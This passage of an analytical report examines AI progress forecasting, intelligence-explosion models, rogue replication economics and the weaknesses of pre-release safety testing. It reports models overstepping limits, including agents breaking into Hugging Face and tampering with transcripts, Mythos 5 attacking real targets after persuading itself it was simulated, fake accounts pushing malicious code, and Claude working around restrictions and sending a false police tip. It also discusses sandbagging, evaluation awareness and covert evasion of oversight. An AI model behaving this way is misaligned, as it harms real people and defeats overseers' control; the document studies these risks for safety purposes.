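On paper, Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours held up better than her reason for abandoning it, since the November estimate was 27 hours. But METR had changed its tasks again, and horizons from different task sets do not belong on the same line. Joining February's 12 hours to November's 27 would give a doubling time of nearly eight months, which implies growth less than half as fast as METR's own rate. The November estimate is also no more exact than earlier ones. If it could be off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found, the true value might be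 anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

METR also tested models on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at such work, but a time horizon based on checkable tasks doesn't measure that progress.

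The gap may be just as large inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from the Epoch index with figures OpenAI and Google published on their agents' real work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's figure works out to about 12 minutes.

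That estimate is probably too high. METR's reported 27 hours is for 50% success, and 80% horizons have usually been four or five times shorter, which suggests five to seven hours, still about thirty times OpenAI's figure. Some of the difference may come from whose working time is counted. If OpenAI counts the time its own researchers would need, its tasks will look shorter than METR's, just as METR's own staff finished its programming jobs in a fraction of the time contractors took. Even an 18-fold difference in speed would not account for the whole gap, so benchmarks probably overstate what agents achieve in ordinary work.

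With those limits in mind, it is easy to project the horizon forward. If it is 27 hours now and doubles every *d* months, then six months from now, in May 2027, it will be

27 × 2^(6/*d*)

With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, this gives about 86 hours, or roughly two weeks of full-time work. With the older doubling time of seven months, it gives about 49 hours, a little over one week. Adding METR's 60-day allowance for unreleased models would raise the 86 hours to about 125. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected from their trend that models would reach a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 27 hours, models would reach it in September 2027 at the faster rate and in mid-2028 at the slower one.

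A predicted time horizon of 49 or 86 hours isn't enough to establish whether the next model will be dangerous. In 2025, METR argued that models with horizons below 20 hours did not pose two particular dangers, automated research and replication. Both predictions and the present figure of 27 hours are above that level, so this reassurance no longer applies. But METR did not claim that models become dangerous at 20 hours, and a model above that level may still not pose these two dangers if it stays unreliable or lacks judgement. The horizon is almost irrelevant to biological weapons, because a novice may need one piece of expert advice rather than two weeks of programming. It also doesn't measure what a model is inclined to do.

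This scale cannot measure some of the most important abilities. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to finish it, and nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis or found the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December. An expert could guess how many hours such problems would take, but nobody could have predicted from a forecast of 49 or 86 hours whether a model was about to solve one.

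## Could danger arrive suddenly while abilities grow steadily?

A small gain in skill sometimes has a large effect on what a model can get done, so steady progress doesn't guarantee that the next model will be only slightly more dangerous than the last. Researchers first argued about this in the context of arithmetic problems and word puzzles.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper gives dozens of examples. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and adding computation made almost no difference until the model reached 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA showed the same pattern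 but needed 68 billion. Some techniques also worked only in large models. For example, writing out the reasoning before the answer helped only above about 100 billion parameters.

Researchers can easily misread a failure in a smaller model. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of what words mean in context, and OpenAI's researchers suspected its design or training. Google's PaLM, which was three times as large but had none of the changes they had suggested, later passed the same test.

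In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such jumps might be a mirage created by the scoring, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Many tests give no credit for a nearly right answer. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *q*. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is *q*⁵, which is 3% when *q* is 0.5, 33% when it is 0.8 and 77% when it is 0.95. Steady improvement on individual digits can therefore look like a jump in the test score. When Schaeffer and colleagues used smoother measures, such as the probability a model gives to each correct token, the jumps disappeared.

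Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, the loss improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance. But they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and partial credit isn't possible. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes later studies that found sharp jumps even with continuous measures. In one line of research, a model stays at chance on a hard task until its overall training loss falls below a critical level. So all-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps but probably not all.

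The scoring explanation also doesn't rule out sudden danger, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing. A password is right or wrong, and a software exploit with one bad instruction usually does nothing. A model's skill at each part of a break-in could improve smoothly while its chance of getting into the network jumped from negligible to substantial. Smooth measures could reveal this in advance, but only to someone who knew which one to watch and how high it had to go. Wei and colleagues had the loss figures for their six tasks but couldn't use them to predict where the jumps would come.

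### Long tasks and small errors

This effect grows stronger as tasks get longer. If a plan has 500 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets 99% of steps right will succeed about 0.7% of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰), while one that gets 99.9% right will succeed about 61% of the time. On a test of single steps, the two models' scores would differ by only 0.9 percentage points.

| Errors per 1,000 steps | Chance of completing 500 steps |
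|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 2.5 | 29% |
| 1.25 | 54% |
| 1 | 61% |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a model by Ord in which an AI is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Under that assumption, halving the error rate doubles the AI's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, moving down this table from 99% to 99.9% would take about a year, or several generations of models at the present rate of releases.

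Real agents lose reliability more gradually than this as tasks get longer. If errors were spread evenly through tasks, a model's 50% time horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon, but METR found a ratio of more than five for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This is probably because the model fails some tasks whatever their length and corrects its own mistakes on others. Its success rate on long tasks should therefore rise less abruptly than the table suggests.

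Better self-correction could also speed this up. A model that errs in 1% of its steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%. Teaching a model to check its work that well could move it from the top of the table to the bottom in one generation, even if it got no better at the steps themselves.

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* expects AI to become 95% reliable within a few years at many tasks where it now succeeds 1 to 5% of the time. It presents this as gradual progress rather than a sudden jump to superhuman skill. That description is fair for most software, but the same improvement in attacking a power grid would make a very unlikely success nearly certain.

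### Copies that pay for themselves

Rogue replication, in which an AI runs copies of itself outside human control, has a break-even point. Suppose each copy earns *e* a month and costs *c* a month to run, and that defenders shut down a fraction *d* of the copies every month. If the copies spend everything they earn on running more copies, their number multiplies each month by

*g* = (*e* / *c*) × (1 − *d*)

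The population grows if *g* is above 1 and dies out if it is below, just as an epidemic does.

In an invented example, 100 copies start with no defenders. After a year, there are 28 copies if each earns 90% of its costs, 314 if each earns 110%, and about 13,000 if each earns 150%. An employer would hardly notice the difference between a worker who earned 90% of its costs and one who earned 110%, but only the second could spread.

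Growth is slow just above break-even. If copies earn 110% of their costs, their population takes more than seven months to double, which leaves time to respond if anyone notices. Defenders can also raise the break-even point by shutting copies down. If they shut down a third every month, the remaining copies must earn 150% of their costs to keep the population steady. Copies that all sell the same work would also push down its price.

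A copy running on stolen computers has almost no costs, so theft could immediately take a model far past break-even. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes a scenario of Christiano's in which AI agents would also never need to earn money to keep running. Rogue agents inside an AI company gain control of the company and copy themselves out of it, until billions of copies control the internet's infrastructure.

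The Hugging Face hack had some of the same elements on a much smaller scale. OpenAI had about 1,200 agents working on cyber tests in isolation from one another, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

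### When AI research feeds on itself

Better AI can do more AI research, which produces better AI. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is research effort. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, doubling the quality of the software doubles the effective research workforce, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), which increases over time if

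*r* = λ / β > 1

*r* is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort improves the software more than enough to supply the next doubling, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, the improvement is too small to do this, and progress slows down.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* from the history of several fields, though they warn that the whole debate rests on shaky data. Tadepalli compares their figures with a new estimate and with older ones by Erdil and colleagues and by Davidson and Houlden:

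| Estimate by | Based on | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

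Most of the central values are above 1, but only one of the ranges is entirely above 1. The estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast. Chan and colleagues point out that this may have inflated them, because some software improvements help only on larger machines. But most of the estimates leave out gains from post-training and better tools, which would raise *r*.

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast the loop would run if Ho and Whitfill are right. Averaging over three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then makes progress 1.31 times faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. That would be extraordinary, but it wouldn't happen overnight, because progress is only a third faster after the first 4.5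 months and takes about a year to triple in speed.

This calculation starts once AI does all the research, while Tadepalli's model covers the earlier period, when people still do part of it. For progress to keep accelerating, AI must take over the remaining tasks fast enough that the work left to people doesn't hold up the rest. It must also become cheaper to run fast enough that the company doesn't have to spread the same chips ever more thinly as AI takes on more tasks.

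Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. Both conditions held in 49% of them, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for deciding what to measure. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest gains in efficiency and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano

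Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have argued for years about whether people would see a threshold of this kind coming. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, Christiano expects continuous progress, whereas Yudkowsky expects something like a phase transition at around human level. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a similar argument in 2008 between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to arrive as gradually as farming or industry had.

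Yudkowsky's best-known example is human evolution. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have gone to the Moon, and nobody could have predicted from studying chimpanzees that a modest change would have such results. Christiano replies that evolution did not select for the ability to build rockets, whereas companies are trying to produce useful AI and will sell a weaker version of any powerful ability as soon as it makes money. In a 2018 essay, he made this testable by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

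If Yudkowsky is right, the next model could be dangerous even if the current one passes its tests and has changed little in the economy, because those facts are almost no evidence about its successor. On Christiano's view, a model that could automate AI research or take over should follow models that do the same things somewhat worse, publicly and profitably, so the next model would be very dangerous only if the current one was already alarming.

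The past two years have produced many of the precursors Christiano predicted. OpenAI treated a model as High for cyber attack in February 2026, six months before it could no longer rule out Critical ability in Astra. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. That is the kind of early, commercially valuable version Christiano described, but five months is a short time to react.

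Yudkowsky's view has also gained some support. OpenAI learned about Astra's cyber abilities only after building it. Yudkowsky and Christiano had also forecast whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8% and Yudkowsky at at least 16%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Christiano's forecast was further off, but a single question can't settle much, particularly when both thought the event unlikely.

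Christiano has since changed his expectations about speed. In November 2026, he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless developers slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He meant AI so much better than people at almost everything that they could hardly compete with it or control it. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results in about a month and to METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

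This forecast is hard to reconcile with Christiano's 2018 prediction. World output would have to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, and it is growing far more slowly than that. If superintelligence arrived within a year and soon transformed the economy, the four-year doubling would not have come first, so the change would count as sudden by his own test.

Even if danger arrives gradually, the next model could be very dangerous, because the warning signs that should come first have already appeared in the areas of cyber attack and AI research.

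### What could keep the change gradual

Limited computing power is the most important brake on the research loop, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the outcome depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. If it can't replace them easily, a fixed stock of chips caps research, however many AI researchers there are.

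A common formula for combining computing power *C* and research labour *L* is

output = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A negative ρ means that neither input can easily replace the other. If both inputs and output equal 1 today and ρ is −0.2, unlimited labour makes the term in *L* vanish and raises output to 2⁵ = 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar limit, about 30-fold, when setting out the argument that a shortage of computing power will prevent an explosion. The limit rules out endless acceleration, but at 30 times the present pace developers would make two and a half years of progress in a month.

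The supply of chips will not stay fixed either. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that models of AI progress that hold computing power constant are conservative in that respect. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments with some success. Training a frontier model can also take three months or more, though developers can improve a model between training runs through post-training.

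Physical experiments slow progress outside computing. An AI can't tell whether a drug works until someone takes it, and new materials need factories and supply chains. Chan and colleagues concede that, for these reasons, even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much. This is a better argument against sudden change in medicine or manufacturing than in software, where a model can test an idea within minutes.

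Defences improve too, but not equally in every field. Defenders can use AI to find and fix software flaws as fast as attackers find them, although organisations are often slow to install the fixes. Attackers have a greater advantage in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must make a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

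AI's abilities are also uneven. The podcaster Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but can't do his video editor's job. Weaknesses like that would hinder replication more than they would hinder a cyberattack. Patel expects AI research to remove many of them, because it has clear measures of success and methods invented for one task have often worked on others.

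### What could change in a single generation

Of the three mechanisms, a jump in reliability on long tasks is the most likely to happen between one model and the next. Suppose a new model halves its predecessor's error rate per step. Its chance of completing a 500-step cyberattack rises from 0.7% to only 8%, but the chance of at least one success in fifty independent attempts rises from 28% to more than 98%. A tester who ran the attack ten times with each model could easily see no successes with the old model and one with the new, and might not realise that anything important had changed.

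A single new generation of models could also cross the break-even point for replication, because the difference in ability between copies that die out and copies that spread may be small. The harm would usually take longer to build up, unless the copies could steal computing power on a large scale. Security at AI companies is therefore especially important, because their data centres hold both the weights and the chips to run them.

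The research loop is unlikely to take full effect so quickly. By Chan and colleagues' figures, even full automation would raise the pace of progress by only about a third in the first 4.5 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also argues that self-improvement has no single starting moment. But the loop would make each later generation of models a bigger advance on the last. At ten times today's pace, two models released four months apart would differ at least as much as GPT-4 and the models of July 2026, and a developer would have those four months to find out what the new one could do.

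## Can tests show that a new model is safe?

A test is most reassuring when it shows that a model can't do serious harm, because then it doesn't matter what the model is inclined to do, who is using it or whether the filters work. The team now called METR made this argument about GPT-4 in 2023 and about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025. By late 2026 the argument had become hard to make for the strongest models, and developers were basing their safety claims on other evidence.

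### The argument from inability

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A catastrophe of a given kind requires a model to complete tasks of at least a certain difficulty.
2. In tests, the model fails at easier tasks than those.
3. The testers got about as much out of the model as anyone could.
4. The model was trying.

If all four claims are true, the model can't cause that kind of catastrophe. The claims were fairly easy to defend in 2023, because agents that failed at much simpler tasks would not have survived on the internet while people hunted for them.

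Tasks that are easier for people can be harder for a model. A model that can't organise a party might still be able to break into a company's network. Failing a task is good evidence that a model is safe only if a catastrophe would require that task or another that depends on the same skill. The 2023 tests therefore included phishing, which a model might need in order to replicate.

### Getting the most out of a model

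Elicitation is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to get a model's best performance. If they do it badly, the test measures their skill as much as the model's, which may have happened with the dog-counting task in 2023.

Testers also have much less time with a model than its later users. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. After a release, thousands of people spend months finding better prompts and building better tools, so a model can become more capable in practice even though its weights stay the same.

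The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complains that METR doesn't test models inside Claude Code or Codex, the programming tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. If engineers get more out of a model with those tools, METR's figures are too low. That would matter little for comparing successive models in the same set-up, but it would make the figures unreliable as a ceiling on what a model can do.

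Similarly, a model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to do so. Testers of dangerous abilities therefore usually want a version without the normal safeguards, although that version is more dangerous to test.

Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that in some apparently successful runs of its long tasks, the agent had cheated, and counting those runs as successes would make it look too capable. If the argument for safety is that a model can't do something dangerous, overstating its abilities is a safer mistake than understating them, though the cheating is worrying for other reasons.

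### When the model passes the test

Tests can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability if the model passes them. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. However, it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

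Testers call a benchmark "saturated" when the best models pass nearly all of it. Easy tasks then show almost nothing about a model's limits. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at 98% of the 82 tasks in METR's set that take people up to four minutes. The post proposes adding tasks that take between 16 hours and five days, and asks why METR, which has the money, had not already done so.

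METR did build harder tasks during 2026, but the critics underrate the difficulty. To find out how long a task takes, a test designer has to pay skilled people to do it. With two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks, that comes to

2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours

of specialists' time, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Failed attempts and the work of designing the tasks come on top. The human attempts alone could easily cost more than a million dollars, which is still small beside the cost of a leading model.

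Time is the bigger obstacle, because the time horizon is already 27 hours and is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best model would complete half of the 32-hour tasks within a month.

To set an upper limit, testers need tasks at which the model mostly fails. If the newest models lose reliability on longer tasks as gradually as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did, they would still complete about 15% of 216-hour tasks, which are eight times as long as their horizon. Having two people each do fifty such tasks would take 21,600 hours, more than ten years of one person's work. A large team could finish in a few months, but the models would have improved again by then.

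Developers have turned to other methods, such as asking their own staff. When Anthropic's tests for entry-level research work became too easy for Opus 4.6, the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully do such a job, and they said no. The researchers knew the model better than outsiders did, but their employer wanted to release it.

### Is the model trying?

Even a hard test would not reveal a model's full ability if the model deliberately did worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They can also train the model on similar tasks, rewarding it for doing well, or check whether its score is suspiciously low for a model of its size and date. METR found that Mythos 5 scored roughly on trend, which is mild evidence that it was not sandbagging, since a model hiding its skill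 would have to guess what score the testers expected in order to match it.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

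Anthropic measured how far its models treated the situation in an automated audit as a test and let that shape a real choice. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity went through each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

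For tests of ability, awareness alone does little damage, because a model that recognises a programming test may still do its best. It's a much bigger problem for tests of what a model is inclined to do. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *s* when it takes a situation for a test and at a rate *r* when it takes it for real, and that it takes a share *a* of the test cases for tests. The testers will then see

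observed rate = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

If *a* is 0.96, *s* is zero and *r* is 20%, the testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.8% of cases. AISI's 96% is not an estimate of *a*, because considering that something might be a test is weaker than believing it. But the example shows why a low rate of misbehaviour in testing isn't reassuring unless the testers also know how much the model's behaviour depends on whether it suspects a test.

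### Relying on the developer's answers

In November 2025, METR could still base its conclusion about OpenAI's model mainly on its own measurement of the model's time horizon. It relied on OpenAI's word only for the claim that the company had nothing undisclosed that would greatly improve the result.

Ten months later, for its September 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had shifted to relying primarily on information from Anthropic and background about earlier models. Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about its capabilities and the factors relevant to controlling it, and let METR interview a member of the team that follows AI research and development. METR supplemented this with a few tests of its own, including a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly and a task in which the model does open-ended research and writes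 it up.

Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. The arrangement has advantages, because a developer has tested its model far more than an outsider can in ten days, and 212 benchmarks give broad coverage. But METR would have had little other evidence if Anthropic's answers had been wrong in 2026, whereas its own measurement in 2025 would have been sound even if OpenAI's assurance had been false.

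These assessments are also limited in scope. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, it used five tasks to examine whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research. It did not aim to verify that the model was below any threshold in Anthropic's policy or to assess its alignment. METR (2026) was uncertain about Mythos 5.2 but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, which is a much weaker conclusion than the argument from inability requires.

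In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risks from automated R&D were very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the argument did not adequately support that claim.

### What safety claims rest on instead

A developer that can't show its model is incapable of harm can still argue that the model is not inclined to do harm, and that safeguards would stop it if it tried. In cases of misuse, the intention comes from a person, so the developer has to rely mainly on safeguards. These can lapse, as Anthropic's biology filters did for its contractors.

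Anthropic's safety arguments have moved in this direction. Its first pilot risk report relied partly on what its models could not do reliably (Anthropic, 2025). The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, from February 2026, made a more specific claim about inability, that the model could not undermine the tests of its own alignment. METR (2026) reviewed that report in March and disagreed mainly about how sensitive those tests were, because evaluation awareness might have weakened their results.

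The August 2026 Risk Report has the most elaborate version. Its section on misalignment covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe. A model might undermine safety research, by slacking or by deliberate sabotage. It might plant flaws in code or training data to benefit later models, run outside the company's control or hidden within its systems, or interfere with other AI developers or governments.

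Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds and treats the risk from each as a product:

risk = chance that it exists × harm it would do if nothing stopped it × chance that safeguards fail

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance that safeguards stop a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | Certain, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely |
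| Unknown and severe, across most situations | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations only | Rated together with harm | Low, counting the chance that it exists | Likely |

Anthropic adds that its eight routes are sufficient and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model. But most of the argument depends on the further claim that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. This is still an inability claim, although Anthropic now has to show that a model couldn't hide an attempt to cause a catastrophe rather than that it couldn't cause one.

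The weakness is how much depends on that one claim. To support "very unlikely" in the table, Anthropic offers four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, the nature of its training, and its alignment assessment. It rates two of these as making severe misalignment unlikely and two as making it somewhat unlikely. Four weak pieces of evidence could add up to a strong case if they were independent, but in each of these Anthropic is largely reasoning that it would have noticed something. If there is a 5% chance that a model can hide its misbehaviour well, there is also a 5% chance that all the evidence from not having seen any loses most of its value.

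Anthropic concedes much of this. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that covert abilities may be stronger than it believes, that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks. Each of these is a bigger worry for a more capable model, so the case for Mythos 5 can't simply be reused for its successors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 records that the company had already raised its overall estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low".

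METR's researchers reviewed the section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Reviewers who see only the report can judge whether its reasoning is consistent, but they can't find a transcript that Anthropic overlooked.

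### What models did outside the tests

In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber evaluations in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases of models breaking into real outside systems. The search missed a batch of records, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. That batch contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, much wider search. A first pass over about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as serious.

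In all four cases, an outside partner had built the test and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it real access. That human error doesn't fully excuse the model. A letter from the office of US Representative Greg Casar quotes Anthropic's account of one case, in which Mythos 5 recognised that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real and "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Casar's office also notes that Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure, and doubts that the company would have found the cases otherwise.

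In a separate incident, testers at AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

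AISI's researchers then recreated the test in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but less often. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model behave worse as well as better, and wrongly believing that nothing is real is itself dangerous. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

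After the four earlier cases, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Bad luck is an unlikely explanation if the behaviour was nearly as common as it was at AISI. At AISI's rate of nine in 43, ten runs of a similar scenario would have had about a 90% chance of showing it at least once. More likely, the audits contained no similar situation, or the model behaved better in them. Anthropic has since added a test in which a misconfigured challenge has no legitimate solution.

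On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further incidents in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune described one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the police marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a model doesn't need frontier abilities to cause this kind of trouble.

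Newer models do better in tests. Help Net Security reported in November that Anthropic had placed Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice they are being tested.

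Suppose Mythos 5.2 misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 whenever it took a scenario for real, and never misbehaved when it took one for a test. By the formula above, it would have to take roughly 92% of the scenarios for tests to bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%. Nobody can rule that out, because AISI reported some suspicion in 96% of its cases. However, Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate in the sandbox, 3.3%, and in Anthropic's audits awareness of being tested affected its choices less often. This suggests that better training lowered the rate, although the audits and the sandbox tests were different exercises. Testers could settle the matter by varying how strongly a model suspects a test and measuring how its behaviour changes, which is roughly what cheema asks Anthropic to report.

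### Why tests before release come too late

Testing before release makes sense for misuse by the public, because the public can't use the model until then. For a model that might sabotage its developer or escape, the danger begins when staff first use it. METR made its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before they were published with the model's release. Model 2 was in internal use in July, with no release to prompt a test.

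METR therefore prefers to assess a whole company at regular intervals. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

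METR considers an assessment every few months much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model at its release. But new models now arrive just as often, and these assessments can miss one that a company trains and starts using between them. So a company also needs its own check before it first uses a model internally, and Anthropic's August report describes such a check.

The pilot was also voluntary, and any of the four companies could have left partway through without METR telling the public. The companies could not veto the final report, but they could withhold unpublished information, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor very relevant.

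## How close is AI to automating AI research?

The threshold for AI research matters most for the next generation because a model that crosses it helps build its successor, which may be even better at research. The ability to help make a biological weapon doesn't speed up the development of the next model in this way. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Jack Clark on where this might lead, with each new Claude "built by the version before it, without human involvement". METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research squeezes many years of progress into months.

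Anthropic says that no AI can yet design and develop its own successor, and that this is not inevitable. But progress can speed up a great deal before AI reaches that point, if it ever does. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and objected that the company had overlooked this possible acceleration. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release.

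### More code, but how much more research?

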